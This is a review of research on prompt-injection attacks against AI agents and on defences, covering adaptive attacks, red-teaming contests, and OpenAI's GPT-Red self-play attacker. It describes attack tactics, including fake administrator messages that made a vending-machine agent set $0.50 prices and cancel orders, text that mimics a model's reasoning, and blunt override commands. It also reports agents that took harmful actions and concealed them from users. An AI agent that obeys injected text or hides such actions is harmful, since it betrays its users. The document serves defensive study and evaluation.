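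These results come from small models that were already dated in 2025, and from an attacker who could see every parameter of both agent and filter. The strings were trained only to control the agent's first action, and they helped much less with the second when the attacker needed the agent to fetch private data and then send it off. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and didn't measure how much it interfered with legitimate use. Their study is good evidence that a defence should be tested with attacks designed for it, but weaker evidence of how well a current product would resist them.

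### Whether designers now test differently

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called RETA and tests it with six adaptive attacks, including the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues. RETA trains an agent to write out its reasoning before each tool call. The agent has to point out anything in the outside material that tries to redirect it, and check that its next action follows from the user's request alone. The idea is that an attacker can reword his own text indefinitely but can't change the user's request.

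To get training material, they first trained an attacker model against the undefended agent, rewarding it both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of attack. The evolutionary search succeeded in 50% of cases against a defender trained only on static attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the varied attacks, and 7.5% against the full version, which added the reasoning.

Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate against RETA was 2.9% on Qwen3 4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% for the undefended models. But each attack ran on only 40 cases, so the 7.5% is three successes, and the true rate for that attack could be as high as about 20%. On Llama, attacks succeeded 9 times against RETA and 12 times against Meta SecAlign, in 240 runs each, which is too small a difference to mean much.

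A more serious doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. He and colleagues picked the 40 cases because a simple fixed attack had already worked on each of them with no defence. An adaptive attacker could start from those fixed attacks and should therefore succeed nearly every time. Yet the six adaptive attacks averaged 32.1% on the undefended Qwen model, and the evolutionary search reached 57.5%. Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of result, in which an attack does worse than one it should at least match, as a warning sign in tests of image classifiers. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the same kind of search reached 100% on two undefended models and 96% on Meta SecAlign, for which He and colleagues report an average of 12.5% on Qwen. The base models differ, but the gap suggests that the attacks used by He and colleagues were much weaker. At least one of them used an attacker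 model with only 4 billion parameters.

He and colleagues report that in some successful attacks on RETA, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In other cases it distrusted information it needed for the user's task and gave up. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, the agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with Meta SecAlign.

They also retested seven older defences, and the results show how little a ranking from one study carries over to another. PIGuard was the most resistant filter in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but in these tests, on Qwen, adaptive attacks had a higher average success rate against it than against any other defence. That rate was 33.8%, slightly higher than with no defence. Across the seven, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones,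 although part of that increase comes from running the adaptive attacks on cases chosen for being vulnerable.

Other designers still rely on static tests. In *RAISED* (October 2026), Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues train an agent to behave the same way whether or not an injection is present. On AgentDojo, their defence lowered the attack success rate for a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and reduced utility by only one percentage point. They state that they consider only attacks written without regard to the defended model. They also report that RAISED is as robust as Meta SecAlign (also called SecAlign++). But a proper search for attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%, so matching it on a static test is weak evidence of robustness.

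Designers have less excuse for not testing against adaptive attacks than they did in 2025, because others have built tools that do part of the work. Besides *AutoDojo*, they can use *PIArena* (2026), which puts many benchmarks, attacks and defences behind one interface. One of its attacks adjusts to the defence's responses, and it beat static attacks on nearly every defence. *AutoDojo*'s attacks, however, sometimes did worse than the static ones, because the program must write something different from every attack it started with, even where an old one would have worked.

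Adaptive testing has also begun to show which defences are worth pursuing. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets protected by nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Restricting an agent's actions is harder than catching a known secret. Narisetty and colleagues have proposed testing rules for this against an attacker who knows them, and they consider the outcome still open.

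Language-model defences seem to be reaching the stage image defences had reached by 2020, when most designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. Readers without special knowledge can check a new paper for this problem by looking up how often the attacks succeeded with the defence switched off. If that rate is low, a low rate with the defence on may mean only that the attacks were weak.

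## Human red teams and public competitions

People still find attacks that programs miss. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd of participants succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer can recruit human attackers by sponsoring a public competition or by hiring a small team of experts. A competition sets fixed goals and produces a very large number of attempts, which the organisers can count. An expert team produces fewer findings, often on questions nobody had defined precisely beforehand.

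### How a competition works

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a public contest to break AI agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

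Each participant picked an agent and tried to make it perform one of 44 forbidden *behaviours*, such as revealing another patient's medical records or deleting a user's calendar. Depending on the behaviour, participants either talked to the agent as its user or wrote text that it would come across in a tool's output. Code names such as Polaris and Capella hid the models' identities, and new behaviours appeared in four weekly waves.

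Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned automated tools and offered $171,800 in prizes. To judge an attempt, the competition used a program that checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, a vote by three language models on the conversation, or both. Participants whose attempts were rejected could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. A "break" is an attempt that the judges accepted as successful.

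| What earned money | Amount | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the most combinations of model and behaviour | $86,000 | Participants move on after one success on a combination |
| A share of a common pool for every break | $45,000 | Easy breaks pay as much as hard ones |
| Being first to break a whole wave of behaviours on one model | $25,800 | Fast, skilled people work on hard targets |
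| Finding harmless requests that agents refuse | $10,000 | Examples of excessive caution |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | More inexperienced participants |

### What the rules do to the data

The common pool rewarded people for attacking weak models, but the largest prizes rewarded them for covering every model. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 76,228 on Llama 3.3 70B, even though each break took about 62 attempts on Claude and 15 on Llama. A second break of the same combination did not improve a participant's ranking, so the success rate in this contest mostly reflects how long people had to try before they could move on.

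The top five participants all finished with 924 breaks and were ranked by speed. There were 968 possible combinations, but two models were added late, so these five had probably broken everything that counted, and the contest couldn't measure how much more they could do.

Other scoring rules would have produced different numbers. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, breaks ties first by the share of a participant's submissions that succeed, then by speed. This encourages participants to hold back doubtful attempts, which raises the measured success rate without making any model weaker.

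Hiding the models' names keeps participants from concentrating on a famous one. In the 2025 contest, however, each model appears to have had the same code name for everyone, so participants could tell each other that Capella, for example, was easy to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that gave each participant a different set of names, which also made the model at the top of the list effectively random. The disadvantage of hiding names is that a real attacker may know which model a product uses and can look up what has worked on it before.

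Running a competition in waves gives participants who join late a chance to win, but models added late face attackers with more practice. OpenAI's o3 received only 13,958 attempts because it was added near the end, and Zou and colleagues warn that the late start may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

Participants who get instant verdicts can improve their attacks, but they also learn what the judge will accept. One behaviour required the agent to write in French, which its instructions forbade, and a participant passed by having it repeat a French word that is almost the same in English. Another required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. The judge passed a participant who had persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so that the price seemed fair. Participants appeal when the judge rejects a real success but have no reason to appeal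 when it accepts a false one, so the errors that remain tend to inflate the count of successful attacks.

Participants had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event, but they could still read the same research. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that one contestant in the email contest made this point. Participants could also reuse their own work. One template in the 2025 contest, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. There were therefore far fewer distinct ideas than successful attacks.

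Gray Swan paid $500 each to the 20 people who submitted the most distinct examples of needless refusals. Developers can use these examples to see where a model is too cautious, but not to estimate how often it refuses ordinary users, since participants were looking for such refusals. Gray Swan also leaves refusals out of its ranking of the models.

### What the 2025 contest found

Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and they broke every model on every behaviour. Success rates per attempt ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These two averages can't be compared with the rates for individual models, because both are above the overall rate of 3.4% and so must use a smaller base than all attempts.

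Zou and colleagues then turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in all. They ran these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. Models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours after one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them after ten.

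ART is cheap to use compared with a new contest. The team's experiments replaying attacks on other models cost around $1,000. But ART is a fixed set of attacks that have already worked, so success rates on it don't predict how often a newly written attack would succeed. Gray Swan also gave the sponsoring companies the full attack data, so their later models may have improved only against these particular attacks. The researchers planned to keep the benchmark private and update it with attacks from future competitions.

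They found little relation between a model's robustness and its size, its general capability or the amount of computation it spends on reasoning. Four pairs of models from Gray Swan's results illustrate this:

| Models compared | Difference | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | The second is about ten times larger | 2.41% and 2.58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B | The second has nearly six times as many parameters | 6.49% and 5.89% |
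| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | More computation per answer | 1.61% and 1.47% |
| o3-mini, normal and high effort | More computation per answer | 4.23% and 4.75% |

The changes within each pair are small compared with the gaps between developers. These models are now old, but Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 13 newer ones. Attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, meaning that more capable models were broken somewhat less often. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so greater capability may still make models substantially harder to break. Still, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both scored around 85% on the science test. A company choosing a model shouldn't infer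 its security from its general ability.

### The indirect-injection competition

The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues report, covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. This is the same event that CAISI summarised as having over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts. The organisers and the number of models also match, and three CAISI staff co-wrote the paper.

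Over three weeks, participants competed for $40,000 by attacking agents in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing in its final reply that anything was wrong. Concealment matters because users often read only the reply.

The condition also lowers the success rates, by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those met the remaining criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 took it far less often, and only about a quarter of those cases met the remaining criteria. So part of the gap between their reported success rates, 8.5% and 0.5%, comes from what the models told the user afterwards.

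Attackers beat Opus in only 0.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They beat Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, but this is true only in the sense that participants had more information and faced fewer defences than a typical outsider would. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters, and switched off reasoning for most models. Better attackers would have achieved higher rates, and dropping the concealment condition would also have raised them.

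Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace on every model. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack, or an old one applied to a new scenario, counted as another success. The steady pace therefore doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. Dziemian works for Gray Swan, which sells security testing and monitoring, and his article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

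Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further editions up to August 2026 and a three-week public contest to attack agents along with the software that runs them in real products. Results from that contest should be better evidence about deployed systems than tests of models with their filters turned off.

### Which attacks work on other models

To test whether attacks that beat one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, and had also found that models from the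 same developer tend to share weaknesses.

The researchers suggest that attacks on strong models exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions. That may be true, but participants could also develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for a hard one. If many of the 44 attacks began that way, it's less surprising that they work on easier models.

A static set of attacks collected from weak models is a poor test of a strong one. Outside researchers can freely download only such a set, because for safety the organisers published just 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. CAISI and AISI hold the full data. Each AI company receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the rest are withheld from it so that they remain useful for testing.

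### Small expert teams

A company that hires experts can choose who attacks and what they see. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI makes these choices. Staff first decide which risks matter most, based on earlier tests and the abilities they expect the new model to have. Ideally, each risk area comes with a question about what might go wrong, who would cause it and who would suffer. OpenAI then looks for people with relevant knowledge. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and bias mattered more. A mix of languages, countries, ages and other backgrounds may also matter, since different people notice different problems.

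The version and interface that testers receive determine what they can learn. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do if its defences fail, but the findings may no longer apply by release. A version with safeguards lets testers look for ways around them. Programming access lets them run many prompts quickly, while the finished product shows what ordinary users would encounter.

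OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants them to discover new risks, and specifies the attacker and the topic when it wants them to examine a known risk. Testers record each prompt and response, the kind of problem, how serious they think it is, and often why. Staff then decide whether the response broke an existing policy. If no policy covers the response, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

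Organisers of a public competition have to define success before the first attempt. An expert red teamer can report behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid, but the number of such reports is hard to interpret as a failure rate because it depends on what the experts chose to examine and on policies that may change afterwards.

### What people add and what they cost

People can notice things they weren't looking for, whereas programs need a goal that they can score. Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encrypt and decrypt text using variants of a common encoding called Base64. OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could encode text for another to decode. A search that rewarded only forbidden answers would have found this ability only by chance.

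People can also find an idea that works across very different situations. In the indirect-injection competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, the attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the organisers might have missed the most widely applicable attack in the competition. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes, so a competition with hundreds of entrants mostly measures what a few dozen people can do.

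Public competitions can buy many attempts with little prize money. The 2025 contest paid less than ten cents per attempt and about $2.80 per successful attack, partly because only 161 people won anything. These figures exclude the cost of running the models, the platform and the judging. Expert teams require more time and money per tester, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford them on a large scale.

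Testers who spend days thinking like attackers and reading disturbing material can become less productive or suffer harm to their mental health, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and psychological support. They also point out that testers may gain a commercial advantage from seeing a model early, and that a leaked jailbreak can help real attackers. As models improve, testers need more expertise to recognise whether an answer is dangerous.

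Human results are also difficult to repeat. The indirect-injection competition ran each attack only once per model, and when the researchers reran the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, successful attacks worked again at least 50% of the time. Running each attack several times would show which successes were reliable. Repeating the whole competition is harder, because the original participants will have learned from the first one and may be replaced by other people.

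*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a series of tournaments in which automated attackers built by five university teams competed against coding assistants that five other teams had designed to resist them. People still supplied the ideas, but anyone who keeps the attacking programs can run them again on a later model.

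## Attackers trained against defenders

Developers can train a language model to write attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did for some of their tests, and use its attacks to test a defence and to train the next model. But an attacker trained this way tends to find one trick that works and repeat it.

### Why trained attackers repeat one trick

The repetition comes from the way training rewards success. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out the rule that two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, follow. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of injections. An injection earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the target carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The rule compares each reward with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

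$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes injections with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the attacker writes six injections for the email assistant, and the only one that works contains a claim that the user's task is already finished. That injection gets an $A$ of about 2.2 and each of the others about −0.4, so the attacker will make the same claim more often next time. Soon most of its injections may rely on it. The formula does not reward novelty, and a new idea will usually fail at first, so training tends to make the attacker less likely to try one.

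If all six injections fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing. This often happens with prompt injection because, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains, the agent has to call the right tool with the right details, and an attempt that nearly succeeds gets no reward. RL-Hammer addresses this by training the attacker on an easy target alongside the real one. *PISmith* (2026) instead keeps the attacker's wording more random and adjusts how much each success counts. The trained attacker in *Learning to Inject* succeeded in 22% of cases against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, which fixed templates failed to break.

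In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to solve the repetition problem. They observed that a model only prompted to write attacks produces varied ones that rarely work, while a trained model produces ones that work but are nearly identical. They had a language model write a long list of goals, such as getting an assistant to urge its user to exercise, and a yes-or-no question for a judge to answer about each. They then trained the attacker on all of these goals.

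The attacks now looked varied by the usual measures, but when the researchers read them, they found that the attacker still relied on a few tactics. So they let it make several attempts in a row at each goal, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it both for succeeding and for using a different style or tactic from those attempts. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and still effective. The models they attacked are long out of date, but researchers training later attackers still struggle to reward new tactics without also rewarding new wording for old ones.

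### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it uses to test and train its other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training by *self-play*, in which the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time by competing with each other. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

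The scenarios came from tasks that OpenAI already used to train agents, such as searching the web, reading email and calendars, and writing code. To turn a task into an attack scenario, the team interrupts the defender when it is about to read some outside material and lets the attacker edit that material first. This gives OpenAI far more scenarios than anyone could write by hand, and the supply grows whenever the company adds ordinary training tasks. One round of training goes like this:

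1. A program picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write. It gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as sending out simulated private data or deleting a directory.
2. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the place it may edit. It drafts an attack and tries it on the defender, within a limited number of queries. After a try, it may see everything the defender did, the probabilities that the defender gave to its words, and the verdicts of judge models.
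3. The attacker submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
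7. Training adjusts both models.

The attacker may edit only one tool result or a small set of unimportant files, such as a search result or a downloaded market report. It can't change the user's request or a file of standing instructions from the user. Without this rule and the check in step 4, the attacker could learn to win by changing things that no outsider controls, such as how the search tool works. In some scenarios the attack must also fit the tool's normal format or stay under a certain length. If the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must keep the facts the user needs. Otherwise the task could fail simply because information is missing, as happened with the overwritten bill in AgentDojo.

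The separate rewards keep the defender from learning to give up. In the agent scenarios, a defender that notices an injection and stops working has resisted the attack, but it doesn't earn its reward because it hasn't finished the task.

The checks still let some questionable attacks through. In one scenario the system's instructions forbade emojis and unusual symbols, and an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguity in the rules like this. Training on such cases teaches a defender something about the grader, but probably not much about resisting manipulation.

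### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

When the team used only one defender in self-play, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They therefore added more defenders, including some that were highly resistant to particular kinds of attack. No single trick works against all of them, so the attacker does better by looking for each defender's weaknesses.

To test this, the team trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each one against the other eight. Many failed, which shows that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each defender, but it might still have had only one or two kinds of attack for each. Wallace and colleagues read GPT-Red's attacks and judged that it also varies them within a single scenario.

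Self-play also discourages attackers from repeating an approach, because the defenders learn to resist it. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell each time this happened and recovered when the attacker found another approach. Early in training, the attackers mostly wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later they learned to write text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the text as something it has already worked out.

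The same experiments compared self-play with simpler methods. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat themselves. Defenders trained by self-play resisted direct injections better than those trained against an attacker that didn't learn, even when that attacker could try out attacks on the defender before submitting one.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

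OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a replica of the indirect-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Much of that lead comes from testing attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red, which was trained to attack, could also test its drafts and did better still. Only the difference between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 when both could practise is evidence that the training helped.

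Attackers also do better when they can learn from each try. In a separate experiment on direct injection by Wallace and colleagues, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it made its queries one after another, seeing each result, than when it made the same number independently. This advantage grew with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues had found the same.

The team also attacked a product in daily use, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers in Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. By making a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator, it then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.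 OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested. The test covered only one agent, and few outside attackers would have such a close simulation, but the attacks did work on a real system whose internal design GPT-Red didn't fully know.

In the last test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios. Each attacker made three runs, and could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what it had learned from the others. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate of the difference.

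### Why people beat one program and lost to another

When Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search in 2025, people won. The two comparisons differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking program | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to search | GPT-Red, trained to attack |
| Target | Several combinations of model and defence | GPT-5.1 without added defences |
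| Feedback to the program | A critic's scores, for up to 800 queries | The defender's behaviour, often with word probabilities and judges' verdicts |
| Human result | 100% of cases, if anyone succeeded | 13%, probably an average over individual attacks |
| Program's result | 69% of cases | 84% of scenarios |

How each team counted human success probably matters most. OpenAI's announcement describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as an average attack success rate. The average is more plausible, because in the original competition people beat Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest success rate per attempt, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have gone unbeaten in far more scenarios than Opus did.

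Even an average over attempts doesn't fit perfectly, because attackers in the competition succeeded in at most 8.5% of attempts against any model. OpenAI presumably used only some of the human attacks or judged success differently.

An average success rate understates what a crowd of attackers can do together. If 100 people attack a scenario and 13 succeed, the crowd has beaten it, but the average is 13%. GPT-Red's failures count less against it, because it practises before submitting an attack and its failed drafts are discarded. The comparison by Nasr and colleagues had instead favoured the human crowd.

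So the two results don't contradict each other. Neither shows whether a skilled person would beat GPT-Red if both had the same number of queries, the same feedback and one final submission. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would miss.

### How GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had already used earlier attackers of this kind on previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how closely they resemble its training:

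| Test | OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Sol failed on 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the replica of the competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work held back from training | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |

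For the third row, the researchers sorted a set of strong attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each field, such as web search, and everything to do with coding agents. This is a demanding test of whether the training generalises. GPT-5.6 improved on attacks and tasks that were absent from its training, but "over 50%" means that nearly half of the attacks may still have worked in the worst of these tests. Because the team chose many of the attacks for their strength, the result does not estimate how often ordinary use would go wrong.

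TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives more exact figures for indirect injection from an August update: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are rates per attempt, and a persistent attacker can try more than once. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate of 0.05%, so quoting only the direct rate gives a misleading picture of an agent that reads email.

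The largest improvement was against text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's earlier attackers had discovered the technique, so the improvement shows how well the company can fix a weakness it knows about. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 lost none of its ordinary capabilities and is no more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

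All these results come from OpenAI testing its own model, mostly with its own attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it against GPT-Red again. In the replica of the competition, GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6, but its own training had ended before GPT-5.6 began learning from its attacks. A low success rate might therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or that it has learned to recognise the way GPT-Red writes them. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

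Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and conversations with several turns. Because it may edit only one place, it also leaves out attacks that spread an injection over several emails. On the other hand, the replica of the competition ran without the filters and other protections around OpenAI's products, so attacks should succeed less often against the finished products than they did in the replica.

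### What attackers from outside OpenAI find

Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5.6 is harder to attack than its predecessors. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), adaptive attacks on agents in simulated workplaces succeeded in 37% of email cases against GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 67% against GPT-5.1. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the rate fell from 44% to 7%, and on Slack from 37% to zero. The detailed results are multiples of one ninth, so each figure probably rests on few cases, but the rate fell in all three settings.

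Attackers that train against GPT-5.6 do much better than the developer's figures might lead one to expect. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, used the RL-Hammer method to train a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters as an attacker. They trained separate copies against GPT-5.6 Luna and against an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, both with and without added defences. One of the defences was SecAlign, the training method behind Meta SecAlign. The other, their own Heads of Security (HoS), limits how much attention each part of the model can pay to untrusted text. They then tried every attacker on every target, using goals from the InjecAgent benchmark that the attackers hadn't seen:

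| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With HoS | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

InjecAgent's fixed attacks never succeeded against any of the four targets. Attackers trained against other models succeeded against Luna at most 6% of the time, but the one trained against Luna reached 36%. A company that tests its agent with an attacker trained against a different model may therefore greatly underestimate the risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar warning about an outside test in which Gray Swan attacked the model with a trained attacker called Shade. Shade had been trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models.

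In the HoS column, the attacker trained against HoS succeeded only 3% of the time, while the one trained against SecAlign succeeded 10% of the time. This is a warning sign, because an attacker that has practised on the target should do at least as well as one that hasn't. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the HoS-trained attacker had too few successes to learn from: it succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained against SecAlign. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. The researchers also ran a white-box attack, which got past HoS in more than half of the cases but needed roughly three times as much computation as against the other two versions.

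As defenders improve, trained attackers will run into this problem more often. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) deals with it by moving an attacker to harder targets in stages. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker initially succeeded in 6.1% of cases within ten attempts, rising to 45.0% after further training on Terra. The team couldn't afford to train it on GPT-5.6 Sol, where the Terra-trained attacker succeeded in 2.9% of cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten. Because 7.3% is close to the attacker's initial rate on Terra, it is weak evidence of how Sol would fare against an attacker trained on it. *Climbing the Hill* calls Sol the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, although Sol failed slightly more often than the other two in OpenAI's indirect tests.

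An attacker doesn't always need training if it can keep trying. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attacks on web agents started from existing injections and adapted over up to 64 attempts. Their success rate against GPT-5.5, which had learned from GPT-Red's predecessors, rose from 0.5% to 65%. Most of that increase came from attacks meant only to change what the agent tells the user, which succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 29% for attacks meant to change something in an application.

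Better general models also make better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon as its strongest attacker and found that defenders resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model improved. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6's results against it will become less informative as attackers get access to newer models.

### Many attacks or many kinds of attack

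A model trained on a larger collection of successful red-team attacks can end up with a worse defence than one trained on a smaller collection. He and colleagues reported such a case in November 2026. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the small open model Qwen3 4B on 560 practice cases. PISmith broke 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection.

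They tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither copy had trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were searches that could make about 250 attempts per case. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's goal in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

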